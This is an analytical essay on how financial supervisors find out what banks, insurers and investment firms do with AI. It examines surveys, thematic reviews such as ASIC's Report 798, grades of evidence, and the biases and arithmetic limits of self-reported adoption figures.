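# How supervisors learn what firms really do with AI

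## What supervisors need to know about AI and how they can find out

Banks, insurers and investment firms have long had supervisors, which are public bodies that oversee firms continuously and can require information from them. As these firms adopt artificial intelligence (AI), their supervisors need to know which decisions the firms hand over to it and who checks the results. They can find out through five main channels: surveys, thematic reviews, on-site examinations, incident reports and whistleblowers.

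A lender might use a model to decide who gets a loan. Because the model learned from past borrowers, its predictions can become less accurate as the economy or the pool of applicants changes, so a supervisor wants to know whether anyone monitors it after launch. In a survey, the lender would answer "yes", as would others. In a thematic review, the supervisor would compare the lender's monitoring policy with those of a dozen competitors, and might find that some check every month while others have no schedule. Examiners on site could ask for the monitoring report from a month of their choice and recalculate the figures. The supervisor would receive an incident report only after the model had failed badly enough to trigger a reporting duty, so it would learn late that the monitoring had missed something. A whistleblower might reveal that nobody at the lender has read the monthly reports for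 months.

All of these answers could be true of the same lender. It could have a policy, produce reports and have ticked the box in good faith, even though nobody is monitoring the model.

### What sets a supervisor apart

A supervisor has a standing right to question a firm, even without a suspicion or complaint, and can press it to change something before anyone has broken a rule. A market regulator writes and enforces rules for everyone who trades in a market. It works largely from public disclosures and trading data, and tends to examine one company closely only when it suspects a breach. A court waits for somebody to bring a case, then judges past conduct on the evidence the parties present. One body can do more than one of these jobs. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and also regulates markets, while the Prudential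 Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

Most of the evidence on how supervisors learn about AI comes from finance, because financial firms were supervised before they adopted AI. Banks need a licence, which puts them under a supervisor, and bank supervisors were already asking about statistical models before chatbots were widely used. Few other users of AI answer to a body with the same routine access to them.

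Even in finance, supervisors have less information about firms' use of AI than one might expect. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, asked its members how they keep track of AI. It received 28 responses covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, and published the results in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). A large majority of respondents gathered some data on adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often, which is slow for a technology that changes from month to month. Respondents also found it much easier to count uses of AI than to judge how much a firm depends on any one of them.

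### The five channels

A supervisory survey is a standard questionnaire that goes to many firms. Answering may be voluntary or compulsory, and the supervisor usually publishes only totals. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), for example, the Bank and the FCA removed the firms' names and grouped the answers by sector. Surveys were the most common way the FSB's respondents collected data on AI. They also give firms more control over what the supervisor learns than any other channel, because firms write the answers themselves.

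In a thematic review, the supervisor studies one subject, such as how banks check an AI model before they rely on it, across a chosen group of firms. The review draws on the firms' documents, written answers and meetings. It helps the supervisor spot weak policies because it compares firms in more depth than a survey does, and a weak policy is easier to recognise beside a strong one.

In an on-site examination, the supervisor's staff inspect a single firm. They choose what to see, question employees, and may test systems and records themselves. An examination costs far more per firm than a questionnaire, so a supervisor has to choose which firms to visit.

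An incident report notifies an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred, and is usually due within a fixed time. The definition determines which events firms must report, so the supervisor may never learn of a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A report also may not show that AI played a part. Many authorities told the FSB that they collect reports of cyber incidents, including those that involve AI, but it can be difficult to pick out the AI-specific events from these reports.

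A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger without the firm's approval. Whistleblowers give supervisors information that the firm has not shaped, but supervisors cannot control whether anyone comes forward or what they report.

Authorities also gather information without asking firms for it, from job advertisements, patent filings and company disclosures. These sources require no work from firms, and some of them update quickly. The FSB counted more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years by the largest American banks, those whose failure could disrupt the global financial system. Such a count gives some indication of where banks are investing, but not of whether anyone monitors a particular credit model.

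### Four grades of evidence

The same channel can produce both strong and weak evidence. An examiner who spends a week at the lender but only interviews managers may learn little more than a survey would have shown. Evidence is therefore worth grading separately from the channel, by who produced it and who selected it.

The weakest evidence is a statement by the firm, such as the head of risk telling the supervisor that the credit model is monitored. A document written for internal use is better, such as the minutes of a meeting at which staff discussed the model's rising error rate, because it was written for colleagues who had to act on it, probably without expecting a supervisor to read it. A demonstration chosen by the firm is stronger still, because it lets the supervisor see something working, as when staff open the monitoring dashboard for a model they have picked. The strongest evidence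 is a test chosen by the supervisor, whose own staff select the model and the month and calculate the error rate themselves.

Auditors of company accounts use a similar ranking. *AS 2201* is a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It ranks four ways for an auditor to test an internal control, from weakest to strongest: asking about it, watching staff at work, inspecting documents, and independently carrying out the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

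The two ladders agree at the top and bottom but not in the middle, where the auditors put observation below documents. People behave well when someone is watching, so a demonstration staged by the firm may deserve less trust than routine minutes from last year. But minutes cannot show that software runs, so the order of the two middle grades probably depends on the question. For the lender's monitoring, the old minutes seem the better evidence.

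Under the same standard, auditors also ask separately whether a control would work if staff operated it as prescribed and whether staff do operate it that way. Both questions apply well to AI. The lender's monitoring policy is evidence about the control's design, but not about whether anyone follows it. Much of what supervisors collect about AI with little effort is evidence of this kind.

The other idea is that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. One whistleblower with a folder of unread reports can show that our lender's control is failing, while no number of survey answers could show that it is working. The PCAOB also requires auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them, whereas a firm that chooses its own demonstration knows in advance what will be tested.

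### Why a firm's account can be wrong

Sometimes the firm does not know. Suppose the lender rents its credit model from a supplier, and the supplier retrains the model but tells the lender little about it. The lender may sincerely report that the model is under control, because it assumes the supplier is handling that. The FCA has warned that firms risk "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

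Firms sometimes withhold what they know about their own AI. The FSB observed that financial firms may hesitate to give details in public settings such as roundtables, and that a firm whose business model relies on AI may be less willing to disclose how it uses it. These firms may only be protecting commercial secrets, but a firm that has found a serious fault in its own model has a stronger reason to keep quiet.

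Sometimes firms misunderstand the question. Many banks buy a model and then modify it. When supervisors asked where models came from, some firms classed these as third-party models, meaning they came from an outside supplier, and others as "internally developed". Both answers were honest, but a supervisor trying to work out how heavily banks depend on a few suppliers would get a different result depending on how each bank had read the form. Firms can also interpret the word "AI" differently. Some authorities borrow a definition from the EU's AI Act or from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, others have written their own, and a few have none. A lender with a twenty-year-old scoring formula could reasonably say that it uses AI or that it doesn't.

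Ignorance and concealment both tend to make a firm look better than it is. They contribute to self-reporting bias, the systematic gap between what a firm says about itself and what is true. Misunderstanding can make a reported figure too high or too low.

The remedies differ too. A phone call can clear up a misread question, and authorities told the FSB that they often need such follow-up conversations to make sense of their data. Legally requiring answers, with penalties for false ones, gives a firm that is hiding something a reason to stop. It does not help when the firm does not know the answer, so the supervisor must then test the model or go to whoever built it.

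### The bank and the builder of its model

Supervisors often cannot go directly to the company that built an AI model. Their powers stop at the supervisory perimeter, the legal boundary between the firms they may oversee and those they may not. Financial law defines that boundary by activities such as taking deposits or selling insurance. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do neither. If a bank uses one of their models to read loan applications, the bank's supervisor can question the bank about that use but has no equivalent right to ask the developer how it trained the model or what went wrong in testing. Respondents to the FSB listed this limit among their difficulties.

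The United Kingdom has given its regulators partial oversight of suppliers to financial firms. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure of its services would threaten the financial system, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee those services. The three published the rules in November 2024. The Treasury had designated no suppliers by 1 April 2026, according to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reported that the Treasury expected to make designations during 2026.

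Designation would still leave a gap, because the regime exists to manage the risk that a supplier's services to finance fail or are disrupted. A model could help an attacker break into a bank even if its own service never failed. The Bank works with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, to understand how frontier AI agents could affect financial stability, but this cooperation gives the Bank no supervisory power over the developers.

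### The "wait and see" dispute

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the House of Commons' cross-party Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that left consumers and markets exposed. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for market shocks that automated systems might set off. It also asked the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same deadline.

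In the Bank's reply on 1 April, Breeden rejected the label and described how the Bank was already tracking AI in the firms it supervises. It was about to run the fourth edition of its survey with the FCA, and the PRA had made AI a priority for its regular conversations with firms in 2026. Late in 2025 the Bank had held three roundtables, with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. The PRA had also held two sessions with chief risk officers, whose topics included monitoring models after launch. An AI Consortium of public and private members had been meeting since May 2025, and Bank staff also spoke to market participants outside the regulatory perimeter. Breeden partly agreed with the Committee on stress tests, and said the Bank was working on AI scenarios for its wider stress testing and for cyber and operational tests.

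The Treasury and the FCA also rejected the charge. Their responses appeared with the Bank's on 16 April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA pointed to a year of extensive contact with industry and to its "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms can experiment with AI on real-world data.

Breeden's list suggests that the Bank was active, but most of the items are occasions on which firms describe themselves, which is the lowest of the four grades of evidence. The letter contains no example of Bank staff testing a firm's AI system, though examiners may well do such work without the Bank telling Parliament. One of the letter's main conclusions is that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the system as a whole. If that judgement rests mainly on what firms have said, it misses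 whatever they did not know or chose to leave out. Breeden added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

The FCA went somewhat further in October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on supervisory work, testing programmes and talks with industry. This is a better mix of evidence, but it is open to selection bias, because firms that volunteer to experiment under supervision are unlikely to be typical. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reproduces a media alert that lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring among the FCA's findings. So at some firms, at least, the answer to the question about the lender's model appears to be no.

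## Surveys of firms

The survey that Breeden had promised Parliament came out on 26 October 2026. It was the Bank of England and the FCA's fourth survey on AI, and 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of them were using AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement.

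The 2% figure represents two of 105 firms, and one more firm ticking the box would have made it 3%. Errors can also enter at every step of producing such a figure, and they do not all bias it in the same direction. The supervisor has to define AI, choose whom to ask and decide whether they must reply. Someone in each firm then counts its systems and fills in the form, and the supervisor adds up the answers and publishes the totals.

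### What counts as AI

In their 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including computer systems that can do tasks "which previously required human intelligence". Read literally, this includes a lender's twenty-year-old scoring formula, because a loan officer used to do the same job. Many firms seem to have counted older techniques. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees and long predates chatbots. It accounted for 32% of use cases, where a use case is one application of AI to one task in a firm. Models based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came second with 10%.

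In 2026, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of all the systems that firms reported. In the 2024 survey, the typical system was a model that predicted outcomes such as whether a borrower would default. Both kinds matter to supervisors, but they go wrong in different ways, and a single adoption figure combines them.

The word "agent" causes similar trouble. Agents of some kind were present at 80% of firms, and the same share had agents that support human decisions. Many people would call a tool that only advises a person an assistant. Fewer firms had agents that take actions within fixed rules (46%) or agents that need human approval for certain actions (22%). If "agent" means software that acts, between 46% and 70% of firms had agents, depending on how much these groups overlap.

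Even with a settled definition, the wording of a survey question can change the answer. The US Census Bureau publishes its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, making it one of the most frequent measures of AI use anywhere. When the FSB described the survey in 2025, the bureau was asking businesses whether they used AI to produce goods and services, and whether they planned to do so in the next six months. If an insurer's staff used a chatbot to summarise meetings and its IT department used another to write code, its finance director could reasonably answer that the firm did not use AI to produce insurance. The bureau reportedly broadened the question in late 2025. If the new question is broad enough, the same director would answer yes, even though nothing at the insurer had changed.

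The Bank's 2024 figures give some idea of how many financial firms might switch their answer in this way. The most common use of AI was improving internal processes, at 41% of respondents, followed by cybersecurity at 37% and fraud detection at 33%. A firm asked only about producing its services could leave out all three. A jump in the Census figures right after a change of wording would therefore be weak evidence that businesses were adopting AI faster.

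### Whom the supervisor asks

In June 2025, Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FIN-FSA) published what it called a thematic review of AI, *The use of artificial intelligence by financial sector actors* (Talvasto, Vaitomaa and colleagues, 2025). The review was a survey, based on a questionnaire that 83 financial companies answered in February 2025. The term "thematic review" may lead readers to assume that the supervisor examined how firms control their AI, when it only asked them.

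The FIN-FSA chose its recipients differently in each sector. It approached every Finnish banking group, the branches of foreign banks and a couple of dozen consumer lenders. Among insurers and payment companies, it picked those it judged capable of developing and using AI, and then asked them whether they used it. Targeting likely users was sensible because the authority was preparing to supervise high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. But the answers cannot show how common AI is among Finnish insurers, because the authority had already left out the ones it thought unlikely to have any.

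Talvasto and colleagues found that all the large and medium-sized companies in their sample either used AI or intended to within two years. For comparison, they cited a Statistics Finland finding that 24% of companies across the economy used AI in spring 2024. Finance is probably ahead of most industries, but this comparison overstates its lead, because a supervisor chose the sample partly for likely AI use and the first figure includes companies that only planned to use AI.

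A survey's adoption rate also depends on the mix of sectors among its respondents. Of the 118 firms that answered the British survey in 2024, 50 were UK banks, 19 were insurers and 18 were international banks. Adoption was 95% among the insurers and 94% among the international banks, but only 57% among financial market infrastructure firms, such as exchanges. At those rates, a survey of equal numbers of insurers and infrastructure firms would show adoption of 76%. If insurers made up three-quarters of the respondents next time, it would show 86%, even if no firm had started using AI in between. That increase is about as large as the one the Bank and the FCA reported, from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026. The actual mix may not have shifted that far, but the regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons.

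Surveys by other organisations give different figures for AI adoption. According to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*, the software supplier Finastra found in its 2026 survey that 99% of UK financial firms use AI. Digital Today reported that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, put adoption in the financial sector at 81%, based on a survey that ran from October 2025 to January 2026. The surveys differ in countries, dates and definitions, so these figures could all be correct for what they measure. Finastra sells technology to banks, so its survey probably over-represents banks that buy technology.

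### Whether firms have to reply

The 2026 British survey was voluntary. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a notice from the law firm Burges Salmon, encouraged all firms to complete it and linked to the online form, which opened in July and closed on the 31st. *BoE probes banks on machine learning use*, a trade press article, reports that the regulators sent the questionnaire for an early edition to more than 200 firms. A supervisor with a list of recipients can at least calculate what share of them replied, but an open call provides no such list.

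The FSB found that a small majority of its members' surveys were voluntary. Members said one of the drawbacks was selection bias, the error that arises when the firms that answer differ from those that don't.

A hypothetical case shows how large that error can get. Suppose a supervisor invites 300 firms to take a survey, 105 answer, and 90 of those (86%) use AI. The share among all 300 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 195 firms that didn't answer use AI, to 95%, if all of them do. To get a single number, the supervisor has to assume how many of those 195 firms use AI. If they use it at the same rate as the respondents, the share is 86%. If they use it at half that rate, it is 58%.

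If a share *r* of the invited firms replies, and a share *p* of those says yes, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range, 1 − *r*, is the share of firms that did not reply. Inviting twice as many firms does not narrow it unless a larger proportion of them answers. The margin of error that pollsters quote covers only chance variation in which firms are drawn, and assumes that every firm drawn gives an answer. For 105 firms drawn at random, it would be about seven percentage points either way.

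These bounds are a worst case, and a supervisor usually knows enough to narrow them. It talks to the largest banks regularly, so it knows without a survey that they use AI. If the firms that did not respond are mostly small brokers, they hardly matter to financial stability, although they may matter a good deal to their customers. But a published percentage gives every firm equal weight, so a missing broker affects it as much as a missing bank.

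The same arithmetic applies within the 2026 survey, where 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the full questionnaire. About 84 of the 105 that did had agents. The share of all 196 firms with agents could therefore be as low as 43%, if none of the other 91 had them, or as high as 89%, if all of them did. This range does not account for firms that never replied.

Firms that don't respond to a survey could be more or less likely to use AI than those that do. A firm without AI may not bother with a long form, which would push the reported share of AI users up. A firm with a great deal of AI has the most to list and may also have trade secrets, so it may not respond either, which would push the share down. One authority told the FSB that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate, which it credited to simple questions that firms with little to report could answer quickly. This suggests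 that longer surveys lose firms with little AI and so overstate adoption, but the only evidence here is one authority's untested explanation of its own success.

A supervisor could fix the coverage problem by making replies compulsory, as some authorities do, but the answers may become more guarded. FSB members use what they collect for supervisory action as well as research, and firms know it. When the Bank and the FCA sent out their early survey, some banks' model risk managers thought it could lead to formal guidance. A bank that expects its answers to shape future rules or prompt a supervisory visit has a reason to have its lawyers review them first. It is probably best to make a few factual questions compulsory for every firm and leave the more awkward ones voluntary and anonymous.

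### Who fills in the form

One employee answers the questionnaire on a bank's behalf. In the 2024 survey, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI said that executive leadership was accountable for it, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named the business areas that use it. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies, so a compliance officer answering on behalf of them all must either consult them or guess.

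At a branch of a foreign bank, the person best able to answer a survey may work in another country. Talvasto and colleagues noted that parent companies usually develop and pay for the AI that foreign banks use in Finland. Someone in Helsinki can say which tools the staff use, but may know little about how the head office in Stockholm or Copenhagen tested them. Many companies also said that they had banned generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, but a manager can truthfully report a ban without knowing whether staff obey it.

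The 2026 answers about understanding are the clearest sign of how much the person filling in the form may not know. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. For supplier systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. The last two figures total more than 100%, so a few firms must have given both answers.

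All of these answers are self-assessments. Nobody tested whether the 77% could explain how their models work, and "deep" surely means different things to a data scientist and a chief risk officer. I expect the gap between the two figures to be more reliable than either figure alone, because the same person judged both kinds of system, presumably by the same standard. Firms are also more believable when they admit ignorance than when they claim knowledge, since they have little reason to invent ignorance.

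The low figure for bought-in systems affects every other answer about them, because a bank that knows a model only through its supplier's assurances can only pass those assurances on to the supervisor. In the same survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting outside AI, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual model checks to suppliers' models. This opacity also keeps financial supervisors from seeing the dangers of frontier models.

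### What counts as one system

Next, firms have to count the AI they use. The 2024 report counts use cases, while press accounts of the 2026 survey refer to AI systems, and the two counts could differ widely. If a bank gives all its employees one general-purpose assistant, and they use it to draft letters, summarise complaints and check code, the bank could report one system or three use cases. Two identical banks could therefore correctly give different answers.

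Firms also cannot report AI models they do not know they have, such as a fraud filter that arrives with an update to payment software. In 2024, respondents expected embedded or "hidden" models, which are built into other products, to be among the fastest-growing risks of the next three years.

A few large firms account for much of the total. Wraight reported that in 2026 almost half of firms had ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all systems. Each of those ten supplied more than 4% of the count on average, so if one of them listed every variant of a chatbot separately, it could visibly change the published percentages for the whole industry. Figures that give a share of firms avoid this problem, but they count a bank with 500 systems the same as a broker with one.

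Firms also rate the materiality of their own systems. For the 2024 survey, the Bank and the FCA defined this as a system's impact, judged by factors such as the number of customers it affects, its role in business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. The share of systems rated high fell from 16% in 2024 to 7% in 2026, although their number rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. The most likely explanation is that firms reported many more minor tools, since productivity and coding agents were the most widely deployed kinds of agent.

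Outside suppliers provided 53% of the high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. The earlier figure is consistent with the 2024 report, in which suppliers provided a third of all use cases and firms rated 16% of those as highly material, the same proportion as for use cases overall. In 2026, out of every 1,000 systems, about 390 came from suppliers, and firms rated 70 as highly material, including 37 from suppliers. Firms therefore rated nearly one in ten bought-in systems as highly material, but only about one in eighteen of their own.

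The third-party share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% to 53%. This is a large shift, in the same direction as the overall third-party share, which went from 17% in 2022 to 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. The average firm may not have more high-materiality systems from suppliers, however, because the number of these systems rose by at least half while the number of responding firms rose by two-thirds. Some of the change in share could also come from how firms label systems, since they classify modified models inconsistently and more of them now adapt general-purpose models that somebody else trained.

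Surveys are weakest at showing how badly a firm would suffer if an AI system failed, which is what supervisors most want to know. Only a few FSB members ask firms how important their AI applications are. The FSB concluded that surveys alone may not be enough to judge this, because it depends on how the AI interacts with the rest of the firm and on how many other firms share the same supplier. A bank can describe those interactions but has no way of seeing how many other firms use its supplier.

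A supervisor can see whether firms rely on the same few providers by combining the answers of many firms. In 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. That share doesn't measure how much firms depend on those providers, because a small trial counts as much as a contract for a bank's core systems. Wraight reported that the Treasury had designated its first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026.

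### From answers to published totals

Just over half of the FSB members that collect data on AI publish aggregate findings, and the rest release nothing. Publishing only aggregate findings protects firms' secrets and probably encourages them to answer, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results.

The Finnish report shows why that matters. It states that 73% of respondents use AI or plan to, and that ten small companies neither used it nor planned to. But if ten out of 83 companies said no, the other 73 make up 88%, so the "73%" looks like a number of companies mislabelled as a percentage. The report also gives the number of responding foreign bank branches as 20 in one place and 29 in another. Elsewhere, the 76 companies that identify themselves as AI users make up 81% of the total, which would mean about 94 companies instead of 83. These discrepancies don't change the general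 picture, but a reader without the individual answers cannot tell which figures are right.

Survey totals also go out of date, and the British survey comes out only every two years, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). When Breeden assured Parliament in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, the latest published edition was more than sixteen months old and contained no figure for agents. Six months later, the new edition reported agents at four out of five firms that answered the full questionnaire.

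A long gap between editions would matter less if the results were easy to compare. The table shows the main figures side by side. The 2024 figures come from the Bank's report, except for the 35%, which comes from Wraight. The 2026 figures come from DIGIT and Wraight.

| | 2024 | 2026 | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 118 | 196, of which 105 complete | Different firms, and a different mix of them |
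| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% | Respondents and scope both changed |
| Third-party share of all AI | 33% | 39% | "Use cases" in one year, "systems" in the other |
| Share of AI with high materiality | 16% | 7% | Depends on how many minor tools firms list |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI | 35% | 53% | Firms classify modified models differently |
| Understanding | 34% "complete", 46% "partial" | 77% deep for in-house, 24% for third-party | One question about all AI became separate ones |
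| High autonomy | 2% of use cases | 2% of firms | A share of applications against a share of firms |

The 2% figures for 2024 and 2026 in the last row match by coincidence. They measure different things, so they don't show whether firms gave AI more freedom. The 2024 figure is the share of use cases that made decisions with full autonomy, and a single bank could have had several of them. The 2026 figure means that two firms had broadly autonomous agents, but it doesn't show how many agents they had or what those agents did.

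Other evidence suggests that firms are cautious with agents. No more than 9% of survey respondents expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even over the coming year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about a Financial Times report, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself. It also notes that the survey's sample was small and that firms supplied the data themselves. Stated bans on autonomous trading are also self-reported.

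### What firms will admit

Despite these faults, surveys do turn up bad news. In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Periodic reviews of systems and tests for leakage were each about as common. Firms that monitor their models have no reason to deny it, but firms that don't may be tempted to say they do, so the true share among these firms is more likely to be below half than above it. A supervisor can thus learn, with very little effort, that the lender whose credit model nobody watches is not a rare case.

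The Finnish questions were less revealing. Of the companies that responded, 82% had a code of conduct for using AI, 63% had ethical rules, 61% had put a particular manager in charge and 51% had an AI strategy. A company can have all four and still never check a model after launch, so Talvasto and colleagues went too far in concluding that the sector had been building "a robust governance for AI". The British figures suggest that many companies are in roughly this position, because almost all firms there had policies but fewer did monitoring.

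The best way to improve a survey is to ask about actions that firms can date, such as when someone last checked the model's error rate, instead of whether a policy exists. Even a vague answer is informative. FSB members recommended limiting surveys to a few valuable questions, which would make them easier to repeat regularly. Over a third of the FSB's respondents with supervisory powers already have some AI-related supervisory reporting, which can give them more detail about individual firms than a survey does.

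Even with these changes, a supervisor would need to see firms' monitoring policies and reports to check whether the half that say they monitor their models actually do.

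## Thematic reviews

A supervisor can ask a firm for its monitoring reports, and in a thematic review it asks a group of firms at once. One completed example is *Beware the gap* (2024), better known as Report 798, from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC licenses firms that lend to consumers or sell them financial services, and it examined whether these firms' controls were keeping up with their use of AI. The controls were roughly keeping up at most of the 23 firms it studied, but had fallen behind at two. One firm had been scoring loan applicants with a model that an internal report described as a "black box".

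### How a review works

The supervisor first chooses which firms to review. ASIC chose 23 firms from banking, credit, general and life insurance, and financial advice that it thought were most likely to be using AI, based on their business models and its own intelligence about them. Some turned out to have barely started, and two reported no use cases of the kind ASIC was asking about.

Next, the supervisor requires firms to list their AI use cases. ASIC sent the firms notices asking for those that directly or indirectly affected consumers as of December 2023, including those still in development. For each one, firms also had to describe the risks they had identified, how they reduced those risks, and how often they monitored the model. The firms listed 624 use cases.

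Compiling the list also tested firms' record-keeping. Some firms needed extra time, and ASIC suspected that they had no inventory of their AI or had spread it across several registers. One firm's policy required staff to enter every model in a central register, but the firm found that some were missing while preparing its answer to ASIC. It could still have truthfully told a survey that it kept a model register.

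The supervisor then reads internal papers and studies some use cases closely. ASIC reviewed detailed information on every use case at firms that had only a few, and chose which ones to study at firms that had many, so those firms could not hand over only their best. It also collected papers on strategy, governance, risk management and monitoring.

In June 2024 ASIC met 12 of the 23 firms to ask for context and clarification. A supervisor that has already read the papers can ask about a particular model instead of AI in general. For example, ASIC asked one firm how it had decided whether to tell customers about a model that affected their insurance claims. The firm said it had considered this when it introduced the model several years earlier, but without a formal process. It had since adopted a disclosure policy but had not applied it to models already in use.

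ASIC published its findings in October 2024 without naming any of the firms.

### What documents add to answers

ASIC asked firms whether their models had a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes some part in the process. Most firms said that most of their models did, but the phrase covered very different arrangements. In some cases, a person made each decision and used the model's output as one input. In others, staff saw only the exceptions, had helped to train the model, or tested it from time to time. Where staff only tested the model occasionally, a customer's application might be turned down without anyone looking at it.

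Firms' policies varied just as much. About half of the firms had updated their risk management policies or procedures for AI, but some of the new documents covered only generative AI, and others stated principles without setting a standard that staff could follow. Only 12 firms had AI documents that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as discrimination, and only 10 had written anything about telling customers that AI was involved. None appeared to have set up a specific way for customers to challenge outcomes that AI had influenced. In the British survey, 94% of firms had policies, principles or standards for AI, but a vague statement of principles would have counted the same as a detailed rulebook.

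Firms' answers also depended on how ASIC asked its questions. When firms listed the risks of each use case, very few mentioned algorithmic bias, systematic errors that treat some groups of people unfairly. When ASIC asked about bias directly, more firms showed that they had considered it, and one said that it did not test for it. A questionnaire with a box for bias gets only the prompted answer, but the unprompted one is probably a better guide to what staff think about in their daily work. Bias matters little in some uses, though, so a firm may have had good reason to leave it out.

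A supervisor with documents from many firms can also compare their practices. ASIC describes two unnamed firms that both used a model to predict whether borrowers would default. At the first, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores, and the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that it had not documented the effect of the change. The second firm noticed unexpected scores during its weekly monitoring, traced the cause, and checked for affected customers but found none. A survey asking whether firms test their credit models might not have revealed this difference, because both could well have said yes.

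### The "black box" credit model

The firm with the black box told ASIC about ten AI use cases. One was a model that predicted whether a borrower would default and produced a risk score. The score was one input into the credit decision, so it could lead the firm to refuse an applicant or offer a smaller loan.

About ten months after the model went live, a senior committee received an internal report which said that the firm had developed it with "limited understanding" of the outside platform it ran on. According to the report, the documentation lacked critical elements, governance was poor and there was no proper monitoring process. Nobody could explain the variables in the model or how they affected an applicant's score. The report also described the model as "stable", but noted that the firm had only a limited ability to monitor it. The firm used the model for several more months, then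 replaced it with a simpler one that it could explain.

A questionnaire would probably have missed most of this. The firm could truthfully have said that it used AI in lending and that the model did not make decisions alone. It might have admitted to a "partial" understanding of its AI, but so did 46% of firms in the 2024 British survey. The person filling in the form might never have seen the committee's papers. Even a careful respondent might not have known that there was a problem during the model's first ten months, before anyone had written the report.

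Direct questions in a good questionnaire would have revealed that the firm was weak. It had no overall AI strategy, produced no policies on how to design, deploy and oversee AI, and had not rated the risk of any of its ten use cases. But the answers would not have led the supervisor to this particular model, or shown that senior people had known about its faults for months and kept using it.

ASIC could read about these faults only because someone at the firm had investigated the model and written down what they found. A firm that never investigates has no such report to hand over, but a supervisor can still draw conclusions from missing documents. ASIC did this with a firm that bought most of its models from suppliers. The firm could not identify the technique behind every model, and it produced no documented process for validating or monitoring them. A missing document is weaker evidence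 than one that records a fault, because the firm may have done the work without writing it up. Document reviews are therefore hardest on firms that examine themselves honestly. If supervisors punish firms for candid committee papers, firms will probably write fewer of them.

### The limits of Report 798

ASIC acknowledges that its sample was not representative of the sectors it came from, because it had picked likely users of AI. The finding that 61% of firms planned to increase their use of AI therefore applies only to the 23 firms reviewed. ASIC also excluded back-office functions, investing and trading, and models that firms use to comply with laws that other regulators administer. Leaving out back-office functions probably excluded a great deal of AI use, since improving internal processes was the most common use of AI in the 2024 British survey.

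The total of 624 is also rough. Some larger firms put several use cases on one line of their answer, and ASIC counted lines unless the firm confirmed a different number, so the real total is probably higher. Eleven firms reported fewer than six use cases each, while three reported more than 100 each. The size bands that ASIC published imply that those three account for between 49% and 80% of the total. Percentages of use cases therefore mostly reflect a few large users of AI. For instance, suppliers had developed at least half of the models at 13 of the 23 firms, but they had developed the models in only 30% of all use cases.

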